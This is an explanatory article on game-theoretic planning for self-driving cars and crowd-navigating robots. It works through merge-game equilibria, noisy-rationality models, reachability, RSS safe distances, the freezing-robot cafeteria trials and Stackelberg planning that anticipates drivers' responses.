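# Game-theoretic planning for robots and self-driving cars that share space with people

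## The problem and the game theory it uses

Game-theoretic planning is a way for a robot to choose its movements when the people around it are choosing theirs and each side's best choice depends on the other's. The standard example is a merge. A self-driving car is near the end of an entry ramp, traffic in the next lane is dense, and the only gap it can reach is in front of a human driver. Whether that driver makes room depends largely on what the car does. The driver may close the gap if the car stays on the ramp and signals, but will probably slow down if it starts to edge across the line. So the car can't predict what the driver will do before making its own plan, because the driver's response depends partly on that plan.

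Human drivers constantly react to one another. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a car nudging into the lane it wants and the cars there slowing down. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that most published planners forecast other vehicles' paths and then steered around them as if nothing the car did could alter them. In dense surroundings, this predict-then-plan approach can end in what Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls the freezing robot problem, where every way forward looks unsafe and the robot stops.

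There are reasons to leave out other drivers' reactions to the car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), surveys models of traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share the road. They point out that models of one vehicle at a time, which treat everyone else as part of the environment, run faster and are simpler to train. Such models also match what a car on the road knows, since it has no access to another driver's intentions and must guess them from motion and context. That is a fair argument for modest assumptions about what a driver is thinking, but it doesn't justify assuming that the driver will ignore the car, as a fixed forecast does.

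### States, actions and plans

A dynamic game is a model in which several parties, each with its own objective, act repeatedly, and every action changes the situation they all face. Cruz (1975) described the elements of such games in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* with economic policy and arms races in mind, but they apply almost unchanged to cars on a ramp.

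The situation at time t is the state, x(t). For two cars, Sadigh puts into it each car's coordinates, velocity and heading, along with the road and lane boundaries. The robot's action u_R(t) and the human's action u_H(t) each consist of a steering angle and an acceleration. A function f, the dynamics, gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

For cars, f is mostly physics. It computes where the vehicles will be a moment later from where they are now and how both drivers steer, accelerate and brake. Because f depends on both drivers' actions, neither driver alone controls how the situation develops.

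Each party also has a reward function, r_R for the robot and r_H for the human, which scores every time step. Both functions take the state and both actions as inputs, so the robot's score can depend on what the human does. That leaves room for manners. A designer may, for instance, penalise the car for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly, as Fisac and colleagues suggest. The robot adds up its scores over a horizon of T steps,

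R_R = r_R(x(0), u_R(0), u_H(0)) + … + r_R(x(T), u_R(T), u_H(T)),

and the human does the same with r_H. In traffic the two totals partly conflict and partly agree, since both drivers want to go first and neither wants a crash; this makes it a general-sum game. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, adds that the two parties need not know each other's reward functions. Sadigh's way round this is to write the human's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a lane edge or to another car, and to estimate the weights from people's driving in a simulator.

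The form of a party's plan depends on what that party expects to know later. An open-loop plan fixes a sequence of actions in advance for the whole horizon, such as speeding up for two seconds and then steering left for one. A feedback strategy is a rule that chooses each action from the state at that moment, such as steering left if the gap is still open and dropping back if the other car has sped up. Cruz notes that open-loop and feedback equilibria of the same game generally leave the players with different costs. The distinction would hardly matter if the robot faced only an obstacle whose motion it knew exactly, because the robot could plan for everything in advance. But when the human follows a feedback strategy, the human's action two seconds from now can depend on what the robot does now, so the robot may gain by acting early to change it. The robot can't influence the human this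 way if both choose open-loop plans simultaneously.

Many robots use a compromise called receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. The robot plans a few seconds ahead (sometimes less), carries out the first step, then observes its surroundings again and makes a new plan. The short-range planner of Fisac and colleagues plans only half a second ahead, in steps of a tenth of a second, and uses a simplified game covering five seconds to estimate what happens beyond that.

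Replanning can make up for a lot of bad prediction. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot avatar, dividing a set of targets between them. The robot assumed that the person would follow the jointly optimal plan, which people did not reliably do. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each target the person reached than when it kept to its part of the original plan. The person and the robot had the same goal in those puzzles, but they don't on a ramp, where a robot that assumes the wrong motive can mispredict the person every time it replans. Replanning also differs from a feedback strategy. The robot will correct itself at the next step, but it may still compute each plan as if neither side would make corrections later.

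### A merge worked out in full

Most of the difficulty remains even when the merge is reduced to one decision each for the robot and the human. The robot can merge or wait, and the human can yield or hold. Each cell below lists the robot's payoff first.

| | Human yields | Human holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot merges** | 3, 1 | −20, −20 |
| **Robot waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If one goes first and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both wait, the gap is wasted and both get 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −20. These numbers are only illustrative, and the size of the crash penalty in particular is a designer's judgement. Game theorists call this game chicken.

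In the table above, neither party has an action that is best whatever the other does. The robot's best response is to merge if the human yields and to wait if the human holds. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, introduce merging with a matrix in which one car does have such an action. If the other car merges early, this car gets 2 for yielding and 1 for accelerating. If the other car merges late, it gets 5 for yielding and 3 for accelerating. Yielding gives a higher payoff in both cases, so the car doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Lin and Tian say that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

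A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans from which no party gains by changing its own plan alone. With four cells it is easy to check them all:

- Merge/yield is an equilibrium. By waiting instead, the robot would drop from 3 to 0, and by holding instead, the human would drop from 1 to −20.
- Wait/hold is an equilibrium too. By merging instead, the robot would drop from 1 to −20, and by yielding instead, the human would drop from 3 to 0.
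- Merge/hold is not, since either party could go from −20 to 1 by backing off.
- Wait/yield is not, since either party could go from 0 to 3 by pressing on.

That gives two equilibria in definite actions ("pure" equilibria), one for each order of passing. The table doesn't determine which one will occur, so a robot that has computed both still doesn't know whether the driver beside it will yield.

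There is one more equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random. Suppose the human holds with probability q. Merging then brings the robot 3(1 − q) − 20q = 3 − 23q on average, and waiting brings it 0(1 − q) + 1q = q. The robot has reason to randomise only if the two are equal:

3 − 23q = q, so q = 3/24 = 1/8.

The payoffs are symmetric, so the same calculation from the human's side gives the robot the same 1/8 probability of merging. Both go, and crash, with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. Both wait with probability 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64. Exactly one goes in the remaining 14/64 of cases. Each side's average payoff is 1/8, whereas even the party that goes second in a pure equilibrium gets 1.

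The mixed equilibrium describes competent drivers very badly, since it predicts a collision in one of every 64 merges and mutual hesitation in about three quarters of them. Each side's probability also depends on the other side's payoffs, because it is set to keep the other side indifferent between its options. Suppose the human is now on a motorcycle, so the crash penalty rises from 20 to 200 for the human only. The motorcyclist still holds one time in eight despite the greater danger, while the robot merges less often, one time in 68. An engineer would need evidence that people act this way before using this equilibrium to predict real behaviour.

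Specifying the order of play gives a clearer answer. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one party, the leader, commits first, knowing that the follower will see the commitment and best respond. If the robot leads, it merges, because the human will then yield and the robot gets 3, whereas if it waits, the human holds and the robot gets 1. If the human leads, the same reasoning has the human hold and the robot wait, so the human gets 3 and the robot gets 1. Each party gets two more points by leading than by following, and who leads determines which of the two pure equilibria occurs. Both would therefore like to lead here, though Cruz mentions that in some games a potential leader may prefer to follow. If each mistakenly believes that it leads, they end up in the merge/hold cell.

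Moving first makes a robot the leader only if the follower sees the commitment and believes it. If a robot has edged over the line and the human does not yield, the robot would rather fall back, for a payoff of 1, than carry on, for −20, and a driver who knows this has less reason to yield. Cruz's survey describes the general problem. A Stackelberg leader's initial plan is generally not the one it would choose if it could replan midway, so perhaps only the first interval of the plan is ever carried out. A receding-horizon planner replans at every step. The survey's remedy is a stricter definition of the solution, under which the leader may use only plans that it would still choose at each later stage. Fisac and colleagues use a solution of this kind for their five-second game, so the car leads only one step at a time and the human can respond to each step.

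In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined six traffic datasets to see whether drivers change speed one after the other or nearly simultaneously, and found that both are common.

### People who choose well most of the time

The merge game assumes that the human computes perfectly. Dragan gives three reasons for not modelling a real person as solving the full dynamic game. The first is the amount of computation. In the simulations of Fisac and colleagues, two cars on a straight highway have a joint state of eight dimensions, and a grid-based solver has to visit every combination of values. With just twenty values per dimension, that is 25.6 billion states. Their simplest version keeps only three quantities (the distance between the cars along the road, the robot's sideways position and the relative speed), which reduces the grid to about 74,000 points. The second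 reason is that a game in which the players have different rewards has many equilibria, and the robot can't tell which one the person is playing. The third is that people don't make everyday decisions this way.

The common substitute is noisy rationality: people choose better actions more often, but not always. In symbols,

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all available actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. The value of an action counts its immediate reward plus the best that can follow from it. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person comes closer and closer to always choosing the best response, so the perfectly rational driver is the limiting case.

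Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the formula to predict a walking person's movements for a small drone. The value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then left to the person's goal. If the goal is a door ten metres away, a one-metre step straight towards it has value −1 − 9 = −10, a step directly sideways about −11.05, and a step backwards −12. With β = 1, the model predicts about 35 steps to a given side and 14 backwards for every hundred towards the door, so the predicted path often strays from the direct route. With β = 5, it predicts only about one step to a given side for every two hundred towards the door.

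In the merge game, suppose that the robot has visibly committed to merging. The human now compares 1 for yielding with −20 for holding, so

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(21β)).

With β = 1 this is less than one in a billion. With β = 0.1 it is about 11 percent. How safe it is to lead therefore depends on β, and a robot that assumes a low β will often prefer to stay behind. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the payoff scale, since doubling every payoff and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. A β estimated with one reward function therefore can't simply be reused with another.

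Under this formula, the human makes mistakes less often when more points are at stake. With β = 1, the human almost never holds against a merging robot, where 21 points are at stake, but yields needlessly to a waiting robot about one time in twenty, where only 3 are. This seems a reasonable model of someone who is paying attention, but it is a poor model of a driver who hasn't noticed the robot, because people aren't more careful around a danger they haven't seen.

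Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues partly avoid this problem by instead treating β as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. In one of their examples, the person walks around a coffee spill that the robot's model leaves out. The detour is sensible, but it looks irrational under the model because the spill is missing, so the robot should spread its predictions wider.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an argument for using an exponential rather than some other rising curve, the core of which goes back to Luce's 1959 work on human choice. The argument requires that the ratio of two actions' probabilities, ψ(d), depend only on the difference d between their values, and not on what else is available. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference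 in value between a and b, and d₂ the difference between b and c. If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential satisfies this equation, and β is the only free constant. The argument needs at least three actions. With only two, such as yielding and holding, many other curves would meet the same requirement, and the exponential is a convention.

The requirement fails when actions resemble one another. If yielding and holding have equal value, each gets probability 1/2. If yielding is then described as two options, lifting off the accelerator and braking very lightly, each with the same value as before, the formula gives all three options 1/3. The chance of holding falls from 1/2 to 1/3 only because the description changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, 2020) traces the problem to the model's origin in econometrics, where people choose among separate options. A path through space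 has any number of nearly identical alternatives. The paper's model accounts for the distance between paths, so that similar paths affect the choice together. In a user study, it explained people's behaviour better than the standard formula.

There are four main views of how a robot should use these ideas to anticipate people. It can forecast their paths and keep clear of them, move first and count on their response, plan for the robot and people to influence each other, or model the limits of human reasoning. The disagreement is partly about facts: who actually moves first in traffic, whether game models predict what human drivers do, and how much time and progress a robot loses by keeping safety margins. It is also about how assertive a robot should be towards people who never agreed to negotiate with it.

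## Forecasting people and keeping clear of them

A predict-then-plan robot works in two stages. A predictor takes the recent positions of everyone nearby and produces a path, or a spread of possible paths, for each person over the next few seconds. A planner then looks for the route that best meets its objectives while keeping clear of all of them.

Keeping prediction and planning separate lets engineers replace the predictor without changing the planner, and score it against recordings of real people. A model of how people respond to the robot is much harder to score, because recordings don't show how people would have responded to a different manoeuvre. Testing on the road is a poor substitute. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put human driving at about one fatal accident per million hours and want self-driving cars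 to be a thousand times safer. By their estimate, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

Predict-then-plan also requires very little cooperation from strangers. A robot whose plan doesn't rely on a pedestrian moving is no worse off if the pedestrian is looking at a phone or doesn't feel like stepping aside. Because it treats people's paths as fixed, the robot also doesn't try to influence how they move, whereas a planner that models people braking for it can use their caution to get ahead. Someone might prefer a robot that doesn't take advantage of their caution even if one that did were equally safe, though people may learn to exploit a robot that always yields.

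All of this assumes that the forecast is roughly right, but a driver the robot expects to hold a steady speed may accelerate. In the strictest method of keeping clear, the robot therefore plans for everything people could do, however unlikely.

### Planning against the worst case

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the states the robot must avoid, such as those in which it overlaps with a person. It then works backwards to find every state from which the person could force a collision within a time limit, however well the robot reacted. These states make up the backward reachable tube.

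Let l(x) be the distance between robot and person in state x, minus the distance at which they touch, so that l(x) ≤ 0 means a collision. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value that l reaches between time t and the end of the horizon, if the robot tries to keep it large and the person tries to make it small. At the end of the horizon, V equals l. For each earlier step,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H), t+1) }.

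For each action the robot might take, the inner minimum finds the human action that is worst for the robot. The maximum then picks the robot action whose worst case is least bad. The outer minimum counts a collision at time t even if the robot and the human separate afterwards. The tube consists of the states where V ≤ 0.

This is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain is the other's loss. The human in it has no destination and doesn't mind crashing. In the merge game, such a human would hold if the robot merged, leaving the robot with −20, and would yield pointlessly if the robot waited, leaving it with 0. Waiting gives the robot its best guaranteed payoff, so it never merges.

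Backward reachability accounts for the robot's ability to react. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) contrasts it with forward reachability, which maps everywhere the person could get to and keeps the robot's open-loop plan out of that region. Forward reachability is overcautious because it ignores that the robot could swerve later. The backward calculation takes more computation, but engineers can run it in advance and store the results for use on the road.

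If the robot is safe against the worst human action, it is also safe against every milder one, as *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) points out, so the guarantee holds whether the person is attentive, distracted or hostile. But it covers only actions within limits that the designer sets, and it holds only if the robot starts outside the tube and its sensors and model of the motion are accurate.

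Those limits have to be fairly tight. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second shares an open hall with a person who can walk at 1 metre per second. If the person tries to hit the robot, the gap shrinks by 0.7 metres every second even when the robot drives directly away. With a ten-second horizon, the tube includes every position within 7 metres of the person, and with no time limit it includes the whole hall. The designer has to shorten the horizon or assume that people won't chase the robot.

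Ruling out some human actions can shrink the tube. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) detects whether the person is acting as leader or follower and considers only the actions that fit that role. The guarantee then depends on detecting the role correctly.

Computing V is also a problem because the grids grow quickly with the number of state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) replaces the grid with a neural network. In one of its tests, a robot faces a simulated human who moves at constant speed, turns within a fixed limit and tries to cause a crash. The evaluation used 20,000 random runs, which provide a lot of evidence about the network's accuracy but don't prove that the robot is safe in every state outside the tube. Reachability calculations can also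 serve as a safety filter over another planner, including a game-theoretic one.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, think that no car can be absolutely safe in traffic. A car in a middle lane with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay off the road. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires that the car never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They present it as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care.

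The simplest part is the safe distance behind another car:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car to be speeding up during that time, at a rate of at most a. After that, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance from the higher speed, and the last the front car's own stopping distance.

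Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it could accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before responding, the rear car covers up to 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

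If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. The gap is safe when the rear car sets off. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, there is at that moment just enough room for the required braking, so the episode ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. The rule applies to each pair of cars separately, so a car can compute the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and obey the strictest.

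*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane in its model. It then derives code from the model in a way that preserves the proof.

The proof still depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it. If the rear car allows for braking of any strength, the last term disappears and the distance rises to 81.5 metres, as though every car ahead were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because a large b_f covers more cases but makes driving extremely defensive.

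They also reject the plainest version of keeping clear, in which a car may change lanes only if everyone else can carry on undisturbed. They consider this over-cautious and expect that such a car would block traffic. Dragan similarly objects that cars that treat people as obstacles may never get to merge or may get stuck at four-way stops. RSS therefore lets the car affect other drivers within limits, without predicting whether the driver beside the ramp will make room.

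### Why a perfect forecast can still freeze a robot

In a crowd, forecasts made separately for each pedestrian quickly become vague. If the robot is unsure of someone's velocity by 0.3 metres per second, its estimate of that person's position may be off by 1.5 metres after five seconds. With enough people, the regions where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that forecasting each person better would not solve the freezing robot problem.

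Trautman gives the full argument in his thesis. Suppose the robot knows exactly which path each of n people will take, and scores each route by its length plus penalties for collisions, with lower scores being better. The room stays the same size, so as n grows, the paths fill more of the floor and the best remaining route gets a worse score. Eventually no acceptable route remains. Uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse, because each person could then be anywhere in a larger area of the floor.

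Forecasting where people will go and keeping clear of them leaves out how people routinely make room for one another, which Trautman calls joint collision avoidance. Suppose four people are walking abreast down a corridor 3 metres wide, and each takes up half a metre. That leaves 1 metre of free width. Spread evenly over five gaps, it comes to 20 centimetres per gap, which is too narrow for a robot half a metre wide. If the people move closer together, they can open a gap of up to a metre for the robot.

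The "perfect" forecast in this argument is perfect only for people who don't react to the robot. A forecast of where they will really walk would include the bunching, which depends on a route the robot hasn't chosen yet. The argument also doesn't establish how dense a crowd must be before forecasts of individuals stop being enough.

Trautman considers two ways to put the reaction in. One is to predict people's paths given the robot's path, on the assumption that they will give way. He rejects it because it credits the robot with full control over the crowd, and expects it to produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. The other, which he adopts, is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together:

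P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path).

Each separate probability comes from a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over smooth curves. He fits it to recorded tracks and updates it as the person moves. The factor ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. For each pair at each moment, it contains a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the width of the margin and α, just under 1, sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 when two people are in the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at 3h.

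The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own part of it, using receding-horizon planning. In the corridor, the most probable combination is that the four people shift slightly and the robot goes through. If they don't shift, the new observations eventually outweigh the initial expectation and the robot goes round. This model has no payoffs or best responses, so it isn't a game. It includes cooperation as a regularity in how people move, but doesn't explain why they cooperate.

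### The cafeteria trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the model in 488 runs over about three months in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to cross 6 metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, whose only instructions were signs at the doors warning of a robot. The researchers gave the robot a sun hat and a tablet for a face because people had hardly noticed a plainer version.

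A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot. He stopped it when it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision.

| Planner | Destinations considered per person | Expects people to make room | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Several | No | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Joint model, basic | One | Yes | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Joint model, extended | Several | Yes | 21 of 108 (19%) |

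The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, where the noncooperative planner did much worse despite having the richer forecast of each individual. The gap was widest in moderately dense crowds. At 0.55 people per square metre and above, the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than 80% of the time, while the extended joint model stayed under 30% at densities up to 0.65. Above 0.8, which is nearly shoulder to shoulder, all three failed consistently.

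Trautman and colleagues also tried a simple reactive planner that drove straight ahead and slowed down for people. It was always safe by design but came to a standstill at densities above 0.55. Human operators drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs and never needed an emergency stop. Trautman and colleagues describe the extended joint model as comparable with these operators at densities near one person per square metre. This can only refer to crossing times, because the model's planner was often unsafe in such crowds.

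The threefold difference in safety is only a rough measure. Trautman himself was the operator, so the count of unsafe runs depends on his judgement, and his presence within a few metres probably affected the crowd. Many of the noncooperative planner's failures also came from creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. In a room with the walls farther away, it might have made more detours and fewer emergency stops. But the robot kept to the walls because the planner found no way through the people, so the trials do support the main claim.

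### Faster replanning, tighter forecasts and newer trials

Defenders of separate forecasts can reasonably argue that growing uncertainty matters less if the robot keeps replanning. It will see people again a moment later, so it needn't commit now to a guess about where they will be in five seconds. Du Toit and Burdick, whose work Trautman discusses, therefore hold the forecast's uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise and rely on replanning, which works well in sparse crowds. A robot that keeps moving and replanning can also benefit when people step aside, even if its model didn't predict that they would. But in a full corridor, the robot may stop or turn away before anyone has a reason to step aside. The noncooperative planner in the cafeteria also replanned continually and was still unsafe in most of its runs.

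A robot can also choose encounters that need less cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from zones where it is likely to freeze. According to the paper's conclusion, this reduces freezing but can't eliminate it "without human cooperation". *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot move with the flow of pedestrians to use space that moving groups have already opened. In 20 trials in a busy science museum, often with about ten people to get around, its developers saw no collisions and no freezing. However, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

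Recent work has also improved the forecasts. *CoCoNav* (2026) combines learned predictions of pedestrians' paths with conformal methods, which use a predictor's past errors to set the width of the region to keep clear. In simulated crowds, it took efficient routes and had few collisions. Simulated pedestrians make room only as they are programmed to, so this result is weak evidence of how real people would respond. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a learned policy that runs 15 times a second. It succeeded in 95% of long-distance office tests, against 80% and 83% for versions with one component removed. In a real outdoor gym, where people often blocked its path, the robot turned aside to let them pass. Better perception and prediction clearly help, but it is hard to tell whether they have raised the crowd density at which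 robots freeze. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many dense-crowd demonstrations don't report controlled densities or test robots in crowds denser than those seen during development.

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested the value of forecasts more directly. Eighty people, two at a time, built towers of blocks in a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the workstations. Half took part in Michigan with a slim robot and half in Toulouse with one weighing 226.8 kilograms. The team tested the same planner with five predictors. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their current velocity. The fourth was a neural network trained on pedestrian data, and the fifth, CoHAN, assumed that people and the robot would share the work of avoiding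 each other.

Smaller forecast errors went with slightly lower team productivity, though also with smoother human movement. Stratton and colleagues explain that two forecasts with the same average error can have very different consequences. For instance, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may plan to pass in front of them and end up blocking their way. This is consistent with Trautman and Krause's view that the accuracy of forecasts about individuals is not the main problem.

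The results also gave little support to the assumption of cooperation. On a measure where positive values mean moving to avoid a collision and negative values mean moving towards one, the robot averaged 0.03 in Michigan and the people −0.04. In Toulouse the figures were 0.18 and 0.02. CoHAN's average forecast error was 1.51 metres in Michigan, worse than assuming that people would stand still, and 0.95 metres in Toulouse. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but the sites differed in other ways too. Only two people were in the room, and they had work to do at places that the robot kept visiting, so customers crossing a cafeteria may well be more accommodating.

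The robot that ignored people reached the most goals per second, and its teams were more productive than those with either the neural network or CoHAN. People presumably walked around it, which was easy because it moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Participants reported more discomfort with it than with the neural-network version, though some found it more predictable.

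## Planning as the one who moves first

Human drivers often get a gap by starting to move into it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that self-driving cars plan this way too. In their view, cars that forecast other drivers' paths and stay out of the way end up defensive and hard to interpret. Their planner predicts how a driver would respond to each plan the car might follow, and picks the one with the best outcome for the car given that response. In a lane-change example from their poster, the car merges behind the human driver if it treats the driver as a moving obstacle, and ahead if it expects the driver to brake.

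The Stackelberg leader in the merge game reasons the same way, merging because the human will then yield. But in that game the payoffs were given and each side had only two options. On a road, the car has to learn what the human driver cares about and search a continuous range of steering and acceleration values.

### Replacing the game with a response

Dragan's three reasons for not solving the full game were the amount of computation, the number of equilibria and the poor fit to how people decide. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, shows how serious the first problem is. Neither side knows the other's reward function, so each would have to infer it from the other's actions while choosing its own. This takes too much computation to be practical even with a finite list of states and actions, and Sadigh knows of no method that handles continuous ones. Even with faster computers,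 the car couldn't tell which equilibrium the driver had in mind, and the driver might not have one in mind.

The planning problem becomes simpler if we assume that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and makes the best response to it, without trying to influence the car. The car then has to solve only one optimisation nested inside another. Making the car the leader also determines which equilibrium to expect (merge/yield, in the merge game), and the driver no longer has to work out what the car expects. However, the modelled driver still finds the best of all possible steering and acceleration sequences, which a real driver does not. The choice of leader also favours the car, and whether drivers accept the follower's role is an empirical question.

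Control engineers call the result an underactuated system, because the car controls its own movements directly but the driver's movements only through how the driver responds to it. Lin and Tian still presented Stackelberg planning for driving in this form in 2025.

Leading can also help the follower. Dragan describes a task in which a robot hands someone an object, such as a mug, that they must then put down. People tend to take it in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist their arm or change grip later. The robot predicts this short-sighted choice and holds the object so that the most comfortable grasp is also a good one for putting it down. The robot and the person have the same reward in this task, whereas a self-driving car in traffic needs a separate estimate of the human driver's reward because it differs from the car's.

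### Learning what a driver wants

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Sadigh describes the driver's reward at each time step with a short list of features:

- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- speed, compared with the speed limit
- heading, compared with the direction of the road
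- closeness to the other car, with a penalty region that stretches further along that car's direction of travel than to its sides

In the weighted sum r_H = w · φ, φ lists the values of these features and w their weights. To find the weights, Sadigh uses the noisy-rationality formula for whole sequences of actions:

P(u_H | w) = exp(R_H(u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(u_R, v)) dv.

Here u_R and u_H are complete plans rather than single actions, R_H is the driver's total reward over the horizon, and the integral runs over every plan v the driver could have followed. The algorithm searches for the w that makes the recorded driving most probable. If a driver slows down to stay in the middle of the lane, the algorithm gives the lane feature more weight relative to the speed feature. The overall scale of the weights takes the place of β.

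The training data came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. This was enough to produce sensible behaviour, but the planner therefore models every driver as having that person's priorities. Because the other cars couldn't react, the recordings suit a model in which the driver takes the other car's plan as fixed, but they can't show how someone drives when they think the other car might back off.

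### Optimising through the response

Let h(u_R) be the driver's best response to the car's plan u_R:

h(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(u_R, u_H).

The car looks for the plan that maximises its own total reward given that response, R_R(u_R, h(u_R)). Trying every plan would take far too long, so the planner starts from a candidate and improves it using the gradient, which gives the change in reward for a small change in each part of the plan. By the chain rule,

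dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(dh/du_R).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan. The second is the effect through the driver's response, which a planner with a fixed forecast leaves out. Most of this expression is easy to compute, but dh/du_R is harder because h is the result of an optimisation and has no formula to differentiate.

Sadigh gets around this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions can raise the driver's reward, so the first derivative is zero:

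∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = h(u_R).

This holds for every plan the car might choose. If the car changes its plan slightly, the driver's response must therefore shift by just enough to keep the derivative at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(dh/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0,

and therefore

dh/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R].

The matrix on the right measures how strongly the car's plan affects what the driver wants to do. The matrix that the formula inverts measures how quickly the driver's reward falls as the driver moves away from the best response. A driver who would lose a lot by deviating responds less to the car's plan.

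A toy example with one number per side shows how this works. Suppose that the car moves a metres towards the driver's lane and the driver slows down by b metres per second. The driver dislikes slowing down, but also dislikes slowing by less than the intrusion calls for, while the car wants the driver to slow but pays for leaving the middle of its own lane:

R_H = −b² − 3(2a − b)²

R_R = 2b − 3a²

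The second derivative of R_H with respect to b is −8, and the mixed derivative is 12, so the driver's response is −12/(−8) = 1.5. For every 10 centimetres the car moves over, the driver slows by 0.15 metres per second. The car's full gradient is −6a + 2 × 1.5, which reaches zero at a = 0.5, so the car moves over by half a metre and the driver slows by 0.75 metres per second. With a fixed forecast of the driver, only −6a remains, and the best choice is a = 0. The car then stays in the middle of its lane and never observes that the driver would have slowed down if it had moved over.

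The full planner repeats the following cycle:

1. Take a candidate plan for the next few moments.
2. Compute the driver's best response to it.
3. Use the gradient to improve the plan, and return to step 2 until it stops improving.
4. Carry out the first action, observe both cars and start again.

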